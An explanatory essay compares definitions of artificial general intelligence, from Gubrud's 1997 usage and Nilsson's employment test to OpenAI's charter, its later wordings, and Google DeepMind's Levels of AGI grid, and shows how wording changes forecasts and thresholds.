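# Economic definitions of artificial general intelligence: OpenAI's charter, DeepMind's Levels of AGI and transformative AI

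## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could not apply that skill to another problem without substantial reprogramming (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*).

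Researchers agree on roughly that much. They disagree about how broad and how good the abilities must be, so two informed people can look at the same system and differ on whether AGI exists. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, with its new model Astra, AGI might have arrived or be close. That month George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had met some older definitions several years earlier but still lacked faculties that others treat as essential.

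### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races for a Foresight Institute conference. Gubrud feared that a country whose factories and armed forces ran without people could rearm very quickly, and he defined AGI with that danger in mind. His definition covered systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now requires a human mind. They could qualify without copying the brain or being conscious, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

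The term caught on separately from Gubrud's paper. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of that paper, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Legg suggested it as the title of a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, which came out in 2007. The book's description of AGI centers on self-understanding, self-control and the capacity to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers built it. It does not mention industry or war. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, a lean time for the field, people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase". The new term gave researchers with that ambition a shared name for their work.

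Computer scientists came to know a simpler form of Legg and Goertzel's definition, in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A cognitive task is one that needs no physical action beyond using a computer or communicating. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) note in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

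### From thinking to doing

An older question is whether a machine can think. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing it with a game in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reports complaints that the game is too behavioural, too tied to language and not grounded in the physical world. Morris and colleagues add that in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled, and that language models already pass some versions. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean a programmed computer that really has a mind, but scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine has one.

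For these reasons, Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it. Such a definition is easier to test, because a company can check whether a program balances its accounts but has no comparable way to check whether the program understands them. The effects on jobs and security also depend mainly on what the system does.

The drawback is that one ability becomes weaker evidence of another. When a person passes an accountancy exam, an employer can reasonably assume they have many abilities the exam didn't test, such as common sense about an odd-looking invoice. That assumption may be wrong for a machine. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that human exams were designed to tell people apart or to judge a person's fitness, so the scores can be misleading when the candidate is an AI system.

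Chess is the standard example of a task that seemed to require general intelligence but didn't. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect, and that in 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still considered grandmaster-level chess a sign that AGI was near. Chess programs later beat the best players but could do almost nothing else. MIRI draws a similar lesson from driverless cars, because Google's engineers avoided much of the difficulty by mapping the roads in detail beforehand. A definition based on ability also doesn't settle whether an AGI would be conscious.

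A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A percentile ranks a score against a comparison group, so a system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 per cent of the group. A model is a trained program, such as a language model, which takes in text and produces more of it. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a browser or accounting software, and carries out a series of steps towards a goal.

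The score depends on whether the test covers a model alone or an agent built on it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form. They concede the awkward result that the same model then rates as more intelligent when engineers put better software around it. They also want test items kept private, because repeating answers seen in training is little evidence of ability.

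### Four choices

Anyone who defines AGI by ability has to decide which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, how well or how cheaply it must do the tasks, and whether it only has to be capable of them or must also be in use. Bookkeeping shows how much each decision affects whether a system counts as AGI.

A definition of AGI first has to settle which tasks count. A bookkeeper at a small firm enters invoices, matches them against bank statements, rings customers about missing receipts, opens the post, and notices when a supplier has billed twice. If only cognitive tasks count, all of these qualify except opening the post. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a similar restriction in its 2025 briefing *AGI*, which reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. If only paid work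 counts, the bookkeeper's unpaid work as treasurer of a choir is excluded. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects that a definition centred on economic value reduces social and scientific questions to economic metrics. That seems right, though any other list of tasks would also reflect somebody's view of what matters.

The comparison group can matter even more. Most adults have never reconciled a ledger, so a program could outperform half of them and still be useless to the firm, while one that outperformed half of all working bookkeepers would be good enough to hire. Google DeepMind researchers have used both kinds of group. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, who test general faculties such as memory and reasoning, propose a representative sample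 of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

A definition of AGI has to settle how well the system must do the work, and the effect of that standard depends on how many tasks it covers. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on AI forecasting, notes that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would in practice be much better than people at many of them. A system that is "human-level" at everything would therefore be well above any human overall. The definition also has to settle whether cost counts. A program that keeps books perfectly at a thousand times a bookkeeper's wage matches her on quality but would not replace her, so a definition that includes price can put AGI years later than one that leaves it out.

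Finally, a definition has to settle whether to test for ability or for deployment, meaning actual use in the economy. Suppose a program can do the whole job in January, but banks and auditors take six years to trust it. A test of ability would date AGI to January, while a test of deployment would date it six years later, even if the program had not changed. Morris and colleagues prefer ability because legal, ethical and social obstacles to deployment have little to do with the technology.

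One argument for economic definitions is that anyone can observe wages and headcounts, while broad ability is hard to establish in a laboratory. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages: a capability exists, organisations use it, and society changes measurably. They note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first used there. They caution that software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

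### Paid work as a yardstick before OpenAI

The idea of measuring AI against jobs is older than OpenAI. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, wrote about AI and employment in 1984, and in 2005 he proposed an "employment test" to replace Turing's. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the central passage. To pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the measure of progress is "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Nilsson's sample, drawn from a public list of job classifications, included both desk work (paralegal, computer programmer and financial examiner) and manual work (dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide). He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too hard, and replied that humans do all of these jobs.

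Nilsson soon loosened one condition. He reasoned that many jobs would disappear for unrelated reasons, as buggy-whip making had, so counting the jobs machines had actually taken would be misleading. MIRI quotes his amendment: "we can test whether or not we have the capability to automate them". His test now required the ability to automate jobs rather than actual deployment, the same choice Morris and colleagues later made.

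The fraction of jobs that machines can do is a flawed measure of general intelligence, because a thousand separate programs, each built for one occupation, could push it close to 100 per cent without any of them being general. Nilsson saw this and, in the abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. Adams and colleagues, a group of AGI researchers, adopted that as their own practical goal. MIRI also leaned towards the employment test. It suggested making the test concrete with a vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, but admitted that probably no single human could pass them all.

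Surveys of experts needed a definition short enough to fit in a question. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a 2012 and 2013 poll of four groups of AI experts about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The phrase "typical human" is unclear, because a typical human would be a poor surgeon and probably a poor bookkeeper. Respondents presumably pictured a typical member of each profession.

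Katja Grace and colleagues kept the term HLMI for their 2016 survey but defined it more strictly. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a smaller group of respondents a differently worded question about "full automation of labor". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* defines this as the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for each occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

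| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Standard | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test, 2005 | Jobs people ordinarily do, manual ones included | People in those jobs | Acceptable | Ability, after Nilsson's amendment |
| HLMI, poll of 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | At least as good | Ability |
| HLMI, survey of 2016 | Every task | Human workers | Better and cheaper | Ability |
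| Full automation of labor, survey of 2016 | Every occupation | Human workers | Better and cheaper | Ability |

### What the wording did to the forecasts

Respondents to the Grace survey put full automation decades later than HLMI, although the two questions, read strictly, should get nearly the same answer. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, every occupation is automatable, and full automation cannot come later than HLMI. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2022 round, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2060 and the date for full automation was 2164. A year later the dates were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart.

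Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 2016 questionnaire requires only that machines "could be built". The word "occupation" may have led respondents to picture real workplaces, with unions, licences and customers who want to deal with a person, and so to forecast when machines would be used rather than when they could do the work. This is a guess, but it would explain why two nearly equivalent questions produced such different dates.

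Forecasts sometimes differed little even when the definitions seemed very different. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reports a median date of 2040 for an even chance of machines that could do most human professions. Early in 2017 the AI professor Toby Walsh put essentially the same wording to other groups, and AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* records median dates of 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for robotics experts and 2039 for non-experts. Grace and colleagues had set a much stricter standard, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet their aggregate forecast was 45 years from 2016, or about 2061. The samples and the methods of averaging differ, so the match with Walsh's AI experts may be a coincidence, but it gives little sign that experts adjusted their dates to the stricter standard.

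Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Asian respondents expected HLMI in 30 years and North American respondents in 74, although both groups were given the same wording. A forecast of "AGI by 2040" is hard to interpret without knowing the exact question and something about who answered it.

Most of the argument over what AGI means now centers on three positions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates a system by comparing it with skilled adults across cognitive tasks. Writers on transformative AI judge a system by its effect on the economy.

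## OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI published its charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory. The mission stated in the charter is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the same sentence defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

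Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the charter's purpose in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). He said there were well-established norms for building a strong technical laboratory, but little precedent for an organisation that wanted its technology to have good long-term effects. Later that month Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave the charter to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he argued that it should become easier and more acceptable for companies to commit publicly to such standards.

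### What the definition does in the charter

The definition determines what OpenAI's mission covers. Under the charter, OpenAI can also fulfil that mission by helping others build safe and beneficial AGI, so it doesn't have to build AGI itself. Opponents of the company's later restructuring relied on this point in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, arguing that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but that building AGI is not its mission.

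An unusual promise in the charter also depends on this definition. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it added that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received reduced payouts or none.

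Any estimate of those odds depends on what counts as AGI. A rival might be one year away from a system better than the average office worker and ten years away from one better than the best specialists. OpenAI should already be helping if the first system counts as AGI, but it can go on competing for most of a decade if only the second does.

The promise applies only if the rival close to AGI is also value-aligned and safety-conscious, and OpenAI did not name anyone to judge whether a rival meets that description. The Next Web left out this requirement when it reported that OpenAI would discontinue its research if another company appeared to be on the verge of AGI.

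### The case for counting work

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer a different definition, but they credit the charter's definition with focusing on what a system does rather than how it works inside, and with offering a possible measure, economic value. People already use pay to compare very different kinds of work, and governments collect pay data.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark measures performance on economically valuable real-world work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that GDPval was missing from the launch materials for Astra in September 2026. A score would have helped readers judge Astra against the charter's definition.

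The better argument for the definition, to my mind an economist's argument more than a computer scientist's, concerns power and income.

Most adults live on wages, their own or a relative's, and they can bargain because employers need their work. If software outperforms people at most paid work, employers need far fewer of them, and money that used to go to wages can go to whoever owns the software. The charter's definition marks that point much more directly than a test of memory or reasoning would. OpenAI's 2018 charter addresses the danger with a commitment to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the subject in April 2026. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes a blog post in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things".

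Power can also shift well before software does most work. Axios reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI rated Astra as potentially able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. Very few people do that for a living, so the ability adds almost nothing to the amount of work AI can do, but it matters a great deal to a government or a bank. AI researchers are also a tiny part of the workforce, but Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expect AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI allowed for some of this in its charter by predicting "broad societal impact before AGI".

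### Reading it phrase by phrase

Small changes to the charter's wording produce a different definition. In its report on the Astra launch, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans. The charter requires a system to outperform humans, so one that only equalled them at everything would meet Fortune's version but not the charter's. The charter also requires this only for most work, so it would include a system that beat people at two-thirds of all work and was hopeless at the rest, which Fortune's version would exclude.

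"Highly autonomous" might describe a system that completes a long assignment without help, or one that also decides what needs doing. A program that prepares a company's accounts without help, but only at a manager's request and subject to the manager's approval, is highly autonomous in the first sense but not the second. OpenAI's recent statements fit the first sense better, because Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, want people to set the direction and AI to stay under human control.

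The plural "systems" leaves open whether one system must do most of the work or many can share it. If many can, a company could meet the definition with a collection of specialised programs, which is the weakness Nilsson saw in the employment test. OpenAI has used both the singular and the plural. In a December 2024 article about its corporate structure, it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system", but described its mission as a continuous objective rather than the building of any single system. Five months later, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) returned to the plural.

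"Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker in a job, the best one, or a team with good tools. Translation software that is better than the average professional translator but worse than the best meets only the first of these standards, or possibly the third as well if a team using good tools does no better than the software alone. Morris and colleagues read the phrase as a demanding one, matching the charter's threshold to "Exceptional AGI", which lies above the level at which a system equals or beats 90 per cent of skilled adults. The charter does not require so high a bar, and the average worker is at least as natural a comparison. Unlike the expert survey of 2016, the charter also sets no condition on price.

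"Most" presumably means more than half, but work could be measured by wages or by number of jobs. If the best-paid third of workers earn 60 per cent of all wages, a system that outperforms only those workers would exceed half of the work measured by wages, but not by jobs.

"Economically valuable" work could mean work that somebody pays for, or any work that would cost money to replace. Parents who look after their own children receive no wage for it, but a nursery would charge. A system that outperforms people in 60 of every 100 paid hours, but can do none of the cooking, cleaning and childcare that families do unpaid, would pass on the first reading. It would fail on the second if there were 60 unpaid hours for every 100 paid ones, because it would cover only 60 hours out of 160.

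"Work" can mean individual tasks or whole jobs. A program might be better than a hotel receptionist at taking bookings, answering complaints and preparing bills, but still be unable to run the front desk on an evening when the card machine fails and two guests have keys to the same room. It would outperform the receptionist only if work means tasks. The word might also include physical work, though Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI intended this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

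Two readings of each of the six phrases give 64 possible definitions. Under the loosest, a collection of separate products that beat average workers at a little over half of paid tasks would count as AGI. The strictest would require one system that sets its own assignments and does whole jobs, including unpaid work, better than the best people in them. Two people could therefore apply the charter honestly and date the arrival of AGI many years apart.

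### Abilities that people don't pay for

Some abilities that most people associate with intelligence have no clear price. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, and conclude that economic value may not capture everything in "general intelligence". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in an interview with Information Age that the definition favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement, and asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

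Morris and colleagues partly answer their own objection by noting that people often pay for these abilities indirectly. Creativity produces books and films that sell, and emotional intelligence may help somebody succeed as a chief executive. Nurses also use emotional intelligence to calm frightened patients, and teachers use it to notice when a child has stopped listening. Comparing a machine with these workers on their whole job would therefore test emotional intelligence too, whether or not anyone paid for it separately.

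The reply shows that such abilities are part of paid work, but not that an AGI would need them. The charter's definition covers only most economically valuable work, so a system could fail at nursing, teaching and fiction and still meet it through accounting, programming and logistics. The definition also weights these abilities by pay, which has little to do with how hard they are. Johnson points out that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If a government doubled the pay of care workers, care would count for more in the total, even though neither people nor machines had become any better at it. When software makes a service very cheap, the service earns less, so the machine's success at it counts for less.

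The reply works even less well for friendship. Companies sell companionship, but much of what people value in a friend is that the friend isn't there for the money, and the market price of an hour of conversation doesn't reflect that.

How much this matters depends on what the definition is used for. A system that can't write a good novel or be a good friend is no less important for OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, or for a government that wants warning of mass unemployment. But as an account of general intelligence, the definition has a gap that the indirect reply only partly fills.

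Morris and colleagues also worry that a system has to be in use before it produces any economic value. This seems a weaker point against the charter, because OpenAI wrote "outperform", and a system can outperform a bookkeeper in a trial before any firm uses it.

### OpenAI's other wordings

In a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", leaving out the charter's references to autonomy, work and "most". A system could meet one definition but not the other. An adviser that answered any question better than the experts but couldn't carry out a project would be smarter than people without meeting the charter's definition. A tireless system of average intelligence might meet the charter's definition without being smarter than people, since much paid work rewards speed and patience. Johnson objects that nobody can measure whether a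 system meets the newer definition until somebody specifies which humans it must be smarter than, at what, and with what tools. OpenAI also played down the threshold in 2023, calling the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

In July 2024 OpenAI gave its staff a scale of five stages, which Bloomberg obtained. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

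| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| Agents | Take actions |
| Innovators | Aid in invention |
| Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

Reasoners would reportedly handle basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate working without tools. According to Quartz, agents would act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second.

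Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the scale did not mention AGI, and asked whether AGI would arrive at the fourth stage, the fifth, or a sixth not yet announced. The charter's definition does not clearly match any one stage. Software that ran a whole insurance company would reach the last stage while doing only a small part of the economy's work. Conversely, a system could outperform individual workers in most occupations and still be bad at coordinating them. Axios suspected that companies were replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to specify as AGI.

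By 2026 OpenAI was using the term "AGI" less. Altman's *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. "AGI" appears in it twice, without a definition, compared with twelve times in the much shorter charter. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the change as a move away from a future AGI and towards present questions about power and the economy.

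The charter's definition fits awkwardly with some of what followed. In June, Altman and Pachocki announced the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", and in the same article wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The two aims are compatible in principle, because a system can be capable of most work without being used for all of it. But a personal AGI sounds more like a very good assistant than a system that outperforms its owner at most jobs. At the Astra briefing in September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from The New Stack in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026), then closed the briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". By the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* discussed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative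 to people, still comparing AI with humans but no longer using paid work as the measure.

### Whether the charter still stands

OpenAI still had the charter on its website in late June 2026, two months after Altman published the new principles. The mission, the definition and the promise to assist a rival had the same wording that Clark gave to Congress in 2018. By contrast, Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years of OpenAI's tax filings, the last of which removed all references to safety.

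The charter has some official standing. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed on certain conditions not to object, including that the new company would use the charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). Earlier that year, OpenAI had quoted the charter's definition in its letter to California's attorney general.

OpenAI has largely stopped relying on the charter in its everyday communications. Its public policy agenda, published in June, named the five new principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). In November, its *About* page still had the charter's line about helping others to achieve the mission, but it defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans".

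The promise to assist a rival is the part of the charter most in doubt. Desmarais concluded from the new principles that OpenAI will no longer step aside, but the texts do not fully support this. The principles omit the promise and instead state that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is much weaker, because OpenAI could collaborate in this way and still compete. However, Altman did not withdraw the old promise in the new document, and OpenAI left it on its website afterwards.

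## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: matching skilled adults across cognitive tasks

OpenAI's charter has a single threshold and does not specify which humans a system must outperform. In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, proposed a scale with several thresholds that compares systems with skilled adults. Their Levels of AGI rate a system on performance, meaning the percentage of those adults it matches or beats at a task, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and were still revising it in September 2025.

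"Levels of AGI" takes the idea of levels from the car industry, which grades vehicles from no automation to full self-driving. Regulators and manufacturers can discuss a level 3 car without first agreeing on when a car counts as self-driving, and the paper aims to make the same kind of discussion possible for AGI.

### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues began by reviewing nine earlier accounts of AGI or something close to it. Five of them are Turing's game, Searle's strong AI, Gubrud's comparison with the brain, Legg and Goertzel's machine that does what people typically do, and OpenAI's charter. The other four date from 2015 to 2023. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, described AGI in 2015 as unspecialised AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's, and suggested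 five tests, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn it into $1 million within several months. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs because they could discuss and attempt so many different things.

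Morris and colleagues drew six principles from this review, mostly from what each account left out or got wrong. Turing, Searle and Gubrud had all tied AGI to thinking, having a mind or resembling the brain, so the first principle is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had considered only breadth. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that attempts mathematics and programming but often gets them wrong isn't good enough at them yet, so the second principle requires performance as well as generality.

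Shanahan and Marcus had both stressed the ability to learn new skills. The third principle therefore covers both ordinary cognitive tasks and metacognitive tasks, which involve one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It excludes physical tasks. Under the fourth principle, a response to the charter's use of economic value, a system qualifies if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

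The fifth principle is "ecological validity", a psychology term for how closely a test resembles real life. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that a computer can mark, but "Levels of AGI" recommends tasks that people value, even if a human has to judge the results. The paper says Suleyman's test has this merit, but warns that a system rewarded only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways. The last principle is to describe several stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

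Morris and colleagues use "value" to mean social and artistic value as well as economic value, so their definition includes abilities that the charter's definition can miss. That breadth makes the abilities harder to weigh against one another. Wages give the charter's definition at least a rough set of weights, but nobody has a comparable unit for adding together the value of a sonnet, a tax return and a letter of condolence.

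### The grid

The grid classifies systems by performance and generality. One column covers narrow systems, which are built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the other covers general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. "Levels of AGI" gave the example systems below these approximate placements in 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
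|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on short essays and simple code | None |
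| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues first called level 4 "Virtuoso" and later changed the name to "Exceptional". They reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a general system at level 5. They suggest that such a system might also do things no human can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

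Language models appear in both the narrow and general columns because their abilities were uneven. As of September 2023, *Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at writing short essays and simple code, but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. That made them Emerging AGI overall. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes the paper as placing current systems at competent narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI, although the paper also lists them in the general column.

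"Levels of AGI" recommends that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks, partly for safety. A system that became expert in chemical engineering before it became competent in ethical reasoning could be dangerous, and an overall rating would hide the problem. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale and treats it mainly as a choice about how people use a system.

### Which adults count

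Above the Emerging level, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Competent AGI is a much higher standard than its name suggests, because it requires a system to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults in most cognitive tasks. Such a system could match an ordinary bookkeeper, translator, programmer, tax adviser and historian, which no one person can do.

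Morris and colleagues don't always follow their rule of comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but most people can't draw well. DALL-E 2 sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers and filled signs with nonsense lettering, so it might not have reached the median among working illustrators.

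### Where the older definitions fall

Rival definitions of AGI can coexist on a scale because each can describe a different level. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view to Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions, including those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman, and could bring rapid social change once reached. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent.

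"Levels of AGI" gives no detailed reasons for placing the two definitions at different levels, but their wording suggests one. Legg's machine has to do what people typically do, and a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults can do that. Such a system would not meet OpenAI's requirement to *outperform* humans if "humans" means nearly all skilled adults, because about half of them would do at least as well. On that reading, the 99th percentile is a reasonable threshold.

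The match is harder to reconcile with the paper's predictions about jobs. "Levels of AGI" predicts that job losses will become a serious risk at Expert AGI, as machines become able to replace workers in more and more industries. Yet it describes the charter's definition as a "threshold of labor replacement" and places it one level higher. Based on the paper's own account of the risks, Expert would have been at least as good a match.

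### How many tasks are enough

The grid has exact thresholds for performance but none for generality. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most cognitive tasks", but *Levels of AGI* does not list the tasks or say what proportion counts as "most". Whether a system qualifies can therefore depend on which tasks are tested and how many it must pass.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Level on this task |
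|---|---|---|
| Writing | 92nd | Expert |
| Coding | 99th | Exceptional |
| Bookkeeping | 70th | Competent |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 45th | Emerging |
| Learning a new procedure | 30th | Emerging |

Suppose these five tasks make up the whole test. The system reaches the Competent level on writing, coding and bookkeeping, so it is a Competent AGI if 60 per cent of the tasks is enough. If the rule is 90 per cent, it is only Emerging, because it would have to pass all five tasks; four would be 80 per cent. It is also Emerging if the metacognitive tasks are compulsory, since it falls short on both.

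Morris and colleagues leave both questions open. They write that a system passing "the majority" of a future benchmark at a given level can be assigned that level for practical purposes. But in the same passage they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality when they set out their principles, but later ask whether any tasks should be compulsory. On the strictest reading of these remarks, the invented system would be rated Emerging for two separate reasons.

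The choice of tasks can also raise the rating. If the list also included editing, summarising, proofreading, drafting letters and writing reports, and the system were at the 92nd percentile in each, it would reach the Expert level on seven tasks out of ten. That is more than three in five, so under the lenient rule the system would go from Competent to Expert AGI without any change in what it can do.

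"Levels of AGI" does not supply a benchmark, on the ground that choosing the tasks is too complex, and needs too wide a range of views, for one group of researchers. It describes a good benchmark as one to which testers would keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. Some tasks would be open-ended enough to need human judges. Designers would also have to decide whether the people in the comparison may use tools. A self-driving car, for instance, should probably be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

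Under this scheme, a claim of AGI is much easier to refute than to establish. A critic only has to find tasks that people typically do and the system can't, while a developer has to show that any undiscovered failures are too rare or too odd to matter. Without an agreed benchmark, critics can keep looking for failures indefinitely.

### Generality in degrees

The grid has five levels of performance above "No AI" but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Google DeepMind's Iason Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that generality comes in degrees. This matters in practice, they argue, because an AI agent's likely effects depend on how narrow or general it is. They propose five grades of generality above zero and place four systems on that scale.

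| Grade | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | The whole range of human cognitive tasks | None |

The objection is fairer to the grid than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wide or narrow, but their grid has only two columns, so a Go program and a self-driving car both count as "narrow". Driving involves planning routes, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades distinguish it from playing Go. The invented system above would be graded G.3 because it works well in several unlike domains, and nobody would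 have to decide whether three tasks out of five make it general.

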